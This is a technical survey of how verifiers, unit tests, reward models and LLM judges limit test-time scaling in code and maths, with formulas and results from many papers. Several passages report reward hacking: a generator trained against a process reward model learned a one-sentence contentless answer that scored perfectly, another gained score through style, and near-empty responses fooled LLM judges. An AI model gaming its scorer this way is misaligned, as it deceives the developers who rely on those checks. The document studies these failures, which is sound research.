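In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) divided a budget of attempts among many problems, favouring those that a related model's past results indicated were solvable. This raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

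Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit differently in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. Rearranging their result shows that sampling until acceptance beats a single unchecked sample by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, which is 45 percentage points in the example. This takes 1/s samples on average, or about 10.5 here. If t equals f, the check gains nothing, however many samples it rejects.

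When a system gets only one attempt, a check cannot raise the success rate, but it can lower it by rejecting a correct answer. Iyengar tested a coding agent with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in one attempt without a check, but only 25.1% when an LLM verifier could reject its patches. Every rejection counts as a failure in these figures, though some users would rather have no patch than a wrong one.

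### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and later versions called HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

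Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen-6B cut off their decimals but passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed were also less readable than correct ones and followed instructions about naming and comments less often.

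The extended tests may also miss some bugs, in which case the true ceilings are even lower. People wrote the original tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how the results would change if a language model wrote them.

The main problem is sometimes how rarely a model writes a correct program, rather than a low ceiling. This was true of the three models tested on CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on it and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks.

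### Why later acceptances are less reliable

For any one question, a tenth attempt that passes is as trustworthy as a first attempt that passes. But Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises with the number of attempts across many questions. Easy questions tend to pass early, so most of those that reach later attempts are hard and rarely get correct answers.

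Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how quickly this happens. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results.

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted answer | Hard tasks among them | Wrong answers among those accepted on this attempt |
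|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | over 99% | 62% |

After one attempt, 56 of every 100 tasks have a correct answer, 11 have a wrong one and 33 have none. Unlimited further attempts would give 16 of those 33 a correct answer and 17 a wrong one.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found more wrong ones on problems where the generator had needed more attempts to get a pass. The paper also derives the effect. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong when one answer in ten passes, and about half are wrong when one in fifty passes.

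### The cost of a wrong answer

The success rate counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct answer a value of 1, each wrong answer a value of −c, and no answer a value of 0.

A system given p, t and f for a question would need no intermediate budget. Returning accepted answers gains more than it loses on average if precision is above c/(1 + c), or 80% when c is 4. Ignoring the computation used, the system should keep sampling until something passes if precision is above that level, and should not try at all if it is below.

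Limiting the number of attempts makes sense because the system doesn't know which questions are hard, and each rejection makes it more likely that the current question is hard. In the two-type model above, the best number of attempts is two when c is 1, one when c is 2 or 4, and zero when c is above about 5.

For the empirical version, the researchers drew from 200 real programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and averaged the results. When c was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At lower values of c, the best number varied a lot between models. As attempts increased, the share of wrong answers rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, so Code Llama could use many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

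### Do strong models get more errors past the tests?

Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger generators produced fewer wrong programs among those that passed the tests. Iyengar reanalysed their samples and seems to find the opposite. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

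Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar both report a false positive rate, but they divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues divide the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of all passing programs, while Iyengar divides it by the number of all wrong programs. The example below combines Iyengar's two rates with invented accuracies of 5% and 90%, and assumes that every correct program passes.

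| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 950 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 22% | 3% |

The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If all tasks were equally hard, resampling the weak model until a program passed would reach at most 78% accuracy, below the strong model's 90% on its first attempt.

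A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs often fail only on unusual inputs, which a short list of tests may not include, whereas a weak model's more often fail on ordinary inputs.

Reward models gave a different result. Iyengar compared how 19 of them scored wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's errors more often. Iyengar then set the passing score separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's errors more often, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong, and the separate passing scores corrected for that. This correction isn't possible with unit tests, which have no passing score to adjust. With either kind of check, a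 false acceptance rate measured on one generator may be wrong for the next.

### Moving the threshold

Choosing a passing threshold turns a numerical scorer into a yes-or-no verifier. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every possible threshold, from (0, 0), where nothing passes, to (1, 1), where everything does. Random scoring produces a diagonal line, while a perfect scorer reaches t = 1 with f still at 0.

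Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, on a given question, p and the ROC curve completely determine how accurate both sampling until acceptance and best-of-N will be. For sampling until acceptance, each point on the curve gives a precision and an average number of samples, 1/s. For best-of-N, the formula is:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other N − 1. Any of the N candidates could be the one that does this, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a given wrong candidate, F is the share of wrong answers that score at least as high, and ψ(F) is the probability that another candidate scores lower. The integral averages over F from 0 to 1.

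With enough computation, both methods approach the same accuracy, mp/(mp + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the ROC curve at (0, 0), or the ratio of t to f at the strictest thresholds. If p is 5%, a slope of 19 gives 50% accuracy, as in the first example, and a slope of 100 gives 84%. Both methods reach 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

Before that limit, sampling until acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. The proof requires a concave curve, one whose slope never increases from left to right. Sampling until acceptance can stop as soon as a good candidate appears, whereas best-of-N always draws all N. However, sampling until acceptance is harder to run in parallel, and the developer controls how many samples it draws only indirectly, through the threshold.

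The ROC curve also explains why results with few samples don't reliably predict results with many. Few samples allow only a lenient threshold, so those results depend on the top right of the curve, while the final accuracy depends on the bottom left. Suppose p is 10% and two scorers, A and B, both give low scores to half of the wrong answers and to none of the correct ones.

| Threshold | t | f | Average samples | Accuracy |
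|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything (A and B) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Reject low scores (A and B) | 100% | 50% | 1.8 | 18% |
| Accept only top scores (A) | 50% | 25% | 3.6 | 18% |
| Accept only top scores (B) | 50% | 0.5% | 18.3 | 92% |

A developer who stopped at 1.8 samples would see no difference between them. Dorner and colleagues prove that for almost any set of accuracies measured up to some budget, accuracy could end at 0% with one scorer consistent with those measurements and at 100% with another. If the curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still stay at its last measured value or rise to 100%.

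The experiments tested the theory with small Qwen and Llama models on school and competition mathematics. For a few questions, 1,000 answers each were scored, and the predictions closely matched the simulated accuracy. The ROC curves came from the same answers as the simulations, so this was mainly a check of the formulas. On the full GSM8K set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples, but their performance diverged with more.

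Measuring t and f directly on labelled answers gives more information than an accuracy curve. With a simulated yes-or-no verifier, Iyengar used 32 labelled samples per task to predict success with up to 8,192 samples, with an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 points for extending the accuracy curve. The advantage was much smaller with real programming tests. When the system instead picked the highest-scoring answer, Iyengar's method did worse than extending the curve, partly because it depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

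The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider training a generator to pass a fixed check while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained generator produces the same answers, with the same frequencies, as sampling the original generator until the check passes.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

The success formula assumes that attempts at a question are independent and that p, t and f stay the same across attempts. Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could make the formula inaccurate, especially with many samples. Repeated answers are harmless if they come from separate draws, because the three rates already reflect how often the generator writes each answer. The independence assumption fails when attempts influence one another. For example, if a system writes one opening step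 and continues it 100 times, a fatal error in that step makes all 100 answers wrong.

A more common error comes from using rates averaged over a whole set of questions, as it does with coverage. Averaging t hides checking programs like those in *VerifierBench* that reject every answer on their task. Suppose t averages 70%, p is 50% and there are no false acceptances. If t is 70% on every task, 20 samples succeed over 99.9% of the time. But if t is 100% on 70% of the tasks and zero on the rest, the success rate can't exceed 70%, however many samples are drawn.

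The rates can also vary together. Iyengar found that the LLM verifier for software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Allowing for this cut the error in predicting success from 5.4 to 2.7 points.

A second generator doesn't provide independent attempts either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same MATH problems, and each solves 38 of the 128 less than 5% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, mixing the two should have added about 5 points, but it added 1.6. Rechecking an answer has a similar weakness, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again.

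## Which wrong answers do verifiers accept, and why?

A verifier checks only part of what makes an answer correct, and the wrong answers it accepts are usually right in that part. Their errors depend on the kind of verifier.

### What tests and answer keys leave out

A wrong program passes its unit tests if it behaves like a correct one on the test inputs. The CodeGen-6B program that cut off decimals, for example, passed because its tests used whole numbers.

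People choose the test inputs and may choose similar ones, so adding more tests may not expose a bug. A thousand more lists of whole numbers would not have exposed the bug in this program. If the inputs were random, adding more would soon expose most bugs. A bug that affects 5% of inputs would go undetected 70% of the time with seven random tests, but only 0.6% of the time with a hundred.

Most mathematics benchmarks compare only the final answer with an answer key, so they accept invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method fails on almost any other fraction.

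*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models reach the right answer through a flawed solution. Six open Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, attempted problems from MATH, the AIME competition and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The search methods included best-of-N, a vote weighted by reward-model scores, and two tree searches guided by a process reward model. Human annotators read solutions step by step and marked one as a false positive if it reached the right answer but skipped an essential step, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated, or misunderstood a concept or the problem. They could ignore slips that had no effect on the answer.

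The study's false positive rate is the share of flawed solutions among those whose answers match the key. It equals one minus precision and differs from the false acceptance rate defined earlier. Flawed solutions with right answers appeared across the models, benchmarks and search methods, and drawing more samples did not make them much less common. They distorted coverage more than other measures, probably because one such solution among N is enough to count a problem as solved. Coverage figures for mathematics may therefore overstate how often a model can write a valid solution.

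A flawed solution that reaches the right number is good enough for someone who needs only the number. But a student who studies the derivation learns something false, and a proof has no final number to match. Flawed solutions can also corrupt the training of other scorers. The labelling shortcut described earlier can mark a wrong step as correct when the solution later reaches the right final answer by luck.

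### Wrong steps that pass

Some process reward models can accept most wrong steps, even though they score every step in order to catch flawed reasoning. *PRMBench* (2025) tested process reward models on 83,456 labelled steps from 6,216 problems. Two of them, ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, accepted over 95% of the correct steps but also, on average, 83% of the wrong ones.

Later work has repeated the measurement with other models and subjects. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives results for five scorers on the same benchmark. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) covers different patterns of reasoning, and *MedPRMBench* (2026) covers medicine. The last column below is the share of correct steps accepted divided by the share of wrong steps accepted. As with whole answers, this ratio determines how much a pass raises the odds that a step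 is correct.

| Benchmark | Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRMBench* | ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 79% | 1.2 |
| | Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 1.4 |
| | ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% | 1.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 2.0 |
| | GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% | 2.0 |
| *Socratic-PRMBench* | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 91% | 57% | 1.6 |
| | Skywork-PRM-7B | 23% | 7% | 3.2 |
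| *MedPRMBench* | Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
| | The benchmark's own model | 95% | 24% | 3.9 |

If half of all steps are correct, a step that Qwen-PRM-7B passes has only a 58% chance of being correct. Skywork's model has the opposite bias and rejects most correct steps, but a step it passes has a 76% chance of being correct. These comparisons are rough because many of these scorers produce a number, and a different passing score would change both rates.

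Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a single wrong step makes a solution incorrect even if the other steps are right. A model that approved every step would agree with 73.1% of the labels. The usual training method also checks the model's rating of each step against its label separately, so it never directly compares a correct and a wrong way to continue the same solution.

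When they trained a model on such pairs instead, the share of wrong steps accepted on *PRMBench* fell from 69% to 47%. Many of the wrong continuations were later steps from the same solution, presented too early. Because the new training changed both the method and the examples, the result doesn't show how much of the bias came from the imbalance alone.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) investigated what scorers respond to by altering solutions and measuring how much the scores changed. Counting accepted steps doesn't reveal this. The solutions came from *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 in which experts had marked the first error, if any. GPT-4o altered them in eight ways, some harmless and some damaging, to create a dataset called PRM-BiasBench. One damaging alteration inserted an unfounded assumption into a step, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20.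 The table shows average changes in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left as it was | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either model's scores, as it should. The unfounded assumptions also had little effect on Skywork's scores. They lowered Qwen's scores sharply on average, but the drop ranged from almost the full amount for some solutions to hardly anything for others. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the paper's text and summary table conflict on which model's scores changed more.

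A small drop in score isn't always a failure, because *ProcessBench* includes solutions that were wrong to begin with, and any that already had low scores could not fall much further. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The table supports this for Skywork's response to unfounded assumptions, but fluency doesn't easily explain Qwen's large drop when the numbers change.

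Their training experiment gives stronger evidence that style matters. They trained a small generator to raise its score from a smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64, but rewording the solutions reduced it to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The generator's accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. Rewording made little difference to the scores of ordinary solutions, but this generator had learned whatever raised its score, including a style that the scorer overrated. A test on ordinary solutions can miss this kind of bias.

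Process reward models can also fail when the generator writes differently from the models whose solutions they were trained on. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues tested seven language models and found that process reward models improved the results of ordinary mathematical models but not those of reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering. They sometimes made the reasoning models' results worse.

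Reward models that score whole answers have similar weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the scorer. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some did much worse when the alteration was hedge stripping, which removes expressions of doubt. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21% of those pairs. A search using that model as its scorer would tend to return overconfident answers.

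### Answers with almost no content

An answer can also pass because it contains too little to be wrong. When Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small generator on scores from Qwen's process reward model, it learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Qwen's model checks each step for errors, and each solution received the score of its worst step. A sentence without any mathematics has no wrong step, so it scored higher than a real attempt at the problem.

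LLM judges have a similar weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many judges accept responses with almost no content, some at high rates. An ordinary generator may rarely write such a response, so this weakness matters mainly when the system samples many candidates or training rewards whatever the judge accepts.

### Why a vote among judges may not help

One way to handle an unreliable judge is to ask several and follow the majority, which works well if their errors are independent. Iyengar tested this approach with eight LLM judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge.

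A single verifier call accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers and 93.1% of the correct ones. If calls were independent and these rates held for every answer, a majority vote of nine calls would accept 52% of the wrong answers and nearly all of the correct ones. The measured vote accepted slightly more of the wrong answers (53.4%) and fewer of the correct ones (95.5%) than this predicts.

The judges often accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. That share would have been about 15% if each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers. Nine calls to randomly chosen judges reach fewer than six different judges on average, so some votes only repeat a judge's earlier verdict.

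A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges would give. If 75% of judges would accept an answer, a single judge picked at random accepts it 75% of the time, and a majority of nine accepts it 95% of the time. If 25% would accept it, the vote reduces the chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%. Voting therefore makes a wrong answer less likely to pass if only a minority of judges would accept it, but more likely to pass if most would.

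Whether this raises precision also depends on its effect on correct answers. Let T<sub>k</sub> be the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F<sub>k</sub> the share of wrong answers it accepts.

For a given share of correct candidates, precision depends only on the ratio of these two rates, as it does with a single check. A vote of k calls therefore lowers precision compared with one call exactly when

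F<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>

Extra votes lower precision when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. If a vote raised false acceptances from 10% to 11% and true ones from 70% to 84%, precision would still rise.

On MATH-500, nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 1.05 and true ones by 1.03, so the condition holds. In a batch with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, precision would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. These figures are averages over all questions, but the condition applies to individual questions, so Iyengar also checked each one separately. The same change had a different effect on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

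| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on each question's highest possible success rate | Fell on 61% of questions | Rose on 86% of questions |
| Average of those highest rates | About 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |
| Change in measured success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

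On MATH-500 the extra calls were mostly wasted but did hardly any overall harm. On GPQA the gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with 4 candidates to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. More candidates bring the success rate closer to the limit set by precision, so improving precision has a larger effect.

For GPQA, a forecast that applied the judges' average accuracy to every question overestimated the gains, predicting 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points. It was wrong because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar instead used the judges' actual verdicts on a sample of other questions, the predictions were within 0.2 points of the measured gains. A developer can therefore find out with little effort whether extra votes are worthwhile, but needs labelled answers from the same kind of task.

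More elaborate ways of combining scorers don't always help either. Weaver, which merges many weak verifiers into one score, selected correct answers on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for the LLM judges. But on GPQA it reached only about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%.

A second opinion is more useful if it draws on information that the first one lacked. Most learned verifiers score each candidate by itself. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that considers all the candidates together, including how often they agree. This verifier improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives. But agreement can also mislead when the generator repeats a mistake across many answers.

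### Does a verifier share the generator's errors?

A verifier may come from the same model as the generator, or from a model trained on similar text. The two could then share a blind spot, where the misconception that produced a wrong answer also makes the verifier accept it. The verifier could also show self-preference, rating text from its own model more highly whether or not it is correct.

Self-preference does not change the ranking in best-of-N if all candidates come from one generator and the judge adds the same bonus to each. With a fixed passing score, the bonus means more wrong answers pass. When candidates come from several generators, the judge may choose its own model's wrong answer over another model's correct one. Shared blind spots are harmful in all three cases because they raise the scores of particular wrong answers.

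In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when an AI judge supplies the training signal, its blind spots carry over into that signal, and the generator can then learn to exploit them. They also suggest that generators and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on the same blind spots instead of removing them. This is part of a general hypothesis about why models learn to exploit scorers during training, and it concerns repeated training more than search with a fixed verifier.

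Different verifiers can make the same errors, as the eight judges did, but those results don't explain why. The judges may have learned from similar text, or the wrong answers may contain subtle mistakes that are hard for any reader to find. Related verifiers can also behave very differently. Skywork's developers built their process reward model by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, yet on *Socratic-PRMBench* it rejected most correct steps, while Qwen's own process reward model accepted most wrong ones. A common origin is therefore a reason to suspect that two models share errors, but it doesn't determine how much their errors overlap.

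Developers can measure how often two verifiers accept the same wrong answers. Suppose the second verifier accepts 20% of all wrong answers, but 80% of the wrong answers that the first one accepts. Requiring both to approve then removes only a fifth of the first verifier's false acceptances, although the second looks strict when tested alone. If their errors were independent, it would remove four fifths. Requiring both also rejects some correct answers that the first verifier would have accepted.

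### Are stronger judges the answer?

General language models have often judged reasoning better than specialised scorers. On *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first wrong step, existing process reward models did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. The best open model was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. *PRMBench* found that commercial language models were less biased towards approval than open process reward models were.

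Reasoning before giving a verdict may also reduce false acceptances. On *PRMBench*, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write out an analysis first, accepted fewer wrong steps than ReasonEval-7B and Qwen-PRM-7B, which do not. But they also rejected more correct steps, so part of the difference comes from their being stricter. In medicine, *MedPRMBench* found that general models used as critics tended to either approve too much or flag too much.

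A verifier's size alone has been a poor guide to how well it catches errors. In *HARVE*, a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than some with 3 and 8 billion on most kinds of altered answer. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B all did poorly at finding the faults in the flawed solutions with right answers described earlier.

Most of the judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably catch many of the errors they missed. But generators have also improved, and their remaining errors may be harder to detect, just as GPT-4o's wrong programs were harder for the HumanEval tests to catch.

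## What goes wrong when partial answers are scored and pruned?

When a search scores partial answers, an early mistake by the scorer can rule out the correct answer before the generator has written it.

### One selection after another

After each step, beam search keeps only the b highest-scoring of K partial solutions, and the generator continues those. At the end, the system returns the finished solution with the highest score or, in a variant that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* describes, the most common final answer.

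The search can't recover a partial solution after discarding it, so the risk of losing every path to the right answer grows with each selection. Suppose each selection has a 0.95 chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can still lead to the right answer, provided the previous selections did so too. The chance of still having one is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, after ten selections and about 0.21 after thirty. To raise the chance after ten selections to 0.90, each selection would need a chance of about 0.99.

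The partial solutions kept after pruning may also be closely related, because the ranking doesn't depend on their origin. If they all continue the same first step, they share any error in it.

### Guided search against plain sampling

Yu and colleagues measured the damage from pruning on GSM8K and MATH. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and built two kinds of scorer from them, a process reward model and an outcome value model. The outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

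They compared the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions independently, without a scorer. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search had the advantage of more computation, since it wrote eight partial solutions for every one it kept.

Guided search was well ahead with a single finished solution, but by 32 solutions it had fallen behind on both benchmarks, with both generators and both scorers. The table shows its lead or deficit in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where level 5 is the hardest. For the "unfamiliar" columns, the training data excluded problems of that level.

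| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Unfamiliar level 4 | Unfamiliar level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

The deficit was generally larger on harder problems. Unfamiliarity increased the outcome value model's deficit on level 5 from 24 to 33 points, but added only one or two points to the process reward model's deficit. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training data, with some step labels missing, contributed to the process reward model's poor results.

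To find the cause, they examined beam searches that used the outcome value model to keep 8 of 64 partial solutions. They had the generator finish each partial solution several times, and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. Across six combinations of model and problem set, between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had discarded every valid partial solution at some selection. On MATH, one success in 16 attempts was enough for a partial solution to count as valid, so keeping it might not have saved the search. A better scorer might therefore rescue fewer searches than these percentages suggest.

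Yu and colleagues gave the scorer more partial answers to choose from by increasing K, but still kept eight. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

The experiment also tested choosing the survivors by a weighted random draw. In the version closest to pure chance, a partial solution with the highest possible score was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with the lowest. Yet this draw kept a valid partial solution more often than strict ranking did, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on unfamiliar level 5 problems. This may be because the eight highest-scoring partial solutions resemble each other and share mistakes, whereas a random eight are more varied. The experiment measured individual selections, so it doesn't show how many more problems a full search would have solved.

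These generators are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on 2026's frontier models, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

### Early scores are the least reliable

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how noisy scores cause a search to discard good partial solutions. A search that keeps only one candidate fails whenever any hopeless candidate outscores all the viable ones.

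Suppose one partial solution is viable, its true value is 2 points above the others, and the scorer adds a normal error with standard deviation 1 to each. The viable one gets the highest score 71% of the time among 8 candidates but only 38% of the time among 64, because 63 nonviable ones are more likely than 7 to include one with a large error. Keeping the top eight of the 64 raises its chance of survival to 79%. Joo and Klabjan point out that a wider beam reduces the risk of pruning the viable solution, since more errors must coincide, but does not remove it.

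Scores may be noisiest early in a solution, when the final answer is still far off. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. A beam search that uses such scores therefore starts discarding partial answers when the scores are least reliable.

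How wide a beam should be depends on the scorer. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful width that grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the true advantage of correct paths and σ is the scorer's noise. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions from ten fields. When the score was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, widening the beam beyond 1 never helped. With a process reward model, the maximum useful width was the largest width tested.

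This is consistent with the deficits on MATH, because beam search can keep solving more problems as the beam widens and still fall behind repeated sampling if repeated sampling improves faster.

### How small errors grow over a long answer

Scoring errors can build up even if the search never prunes anything. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies a sampler that builds an answer piece by piece. It chooses each piece with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that piece times the score of the resulting partial answer. If the score were exactly the partial answer's chance of ending in a correct answer, the sampler would write only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator does.

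One of the paper's examples uses a generator that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where an answer is correct if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every partial answer ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the sampler writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This error is small for one letter, but the gap between the sampler's distribution and the right one grows roughly as ε√H, where H is the answer's length. Measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, the gap is about 0.19 at 100 letters and 0.98 at 10,000. Every answer is still correct, but the sampler produces them in the wrong proportions.

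In another example, the answers themselves get worse. The generator writes zeros and ones at random. Ones are better, and an ideal sampler would write 73% ones. Each digit affects the score only after the next digit has been written, so the two options for the next digit always receive equal scores. The sampler therefore writes 50% ones, no better than the generator alone, even though no score is ever wrong by more than a factor of two. A bad digit does lower the score one step later, but the sampler cannot go back to change it.

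### A sampler that can backtrack

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler erase its last piece. Their algorithm, VGB, starts with an empty answer and repeats the following move. With probability ½ it does nothing, which the proof requires. Otherwise it chooses among these options:

- Go back one piece, with weight V̂(current partial answer), where V̂ is the score.
- Add a particular next piece, with weight equal to the generator's probability for that piece times V̂(extended partial answer).

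The algorithm can only add to an empty answer and only remove parts from a complete one. After a fixed number of moves, it returns its current answer if that answer is complete, and otherwise starts again.

When a partial answer scores higher than its possible continuations do on average, the sampler is more likely to go back, so it can undo a mistake even if the score drops one step late. For example, if the current score is 0.6 and the continuations average 0.2, weighted by the generator's probabilities, the chance of going back when the sampler moves is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. With exact scores, the two figures would be equal, and the sampler would be equally likely to go back or forward.

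The main guarantee requires exact scores for complete answers but allows scores for partial answers to be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + ε in either direction. Under these conditions, about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, are enough to get the distribution of complete answers within total variation distance δ of the right one. Each run ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the total work grows roughly as H³. Scoring errors still slow the sampler, but the distortion they cause no longer grows with answer length.

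This protection can require many more moves if the scorer badly underrates a good partial answer. If the true chance of success is 50% and the score is 0.5%, the error factor is 100, and the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of 100 million. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for when errors are small only on average and the score for complete answers is not exact. In that case, the sampler will not make most of the right answers too rare, but the bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵.

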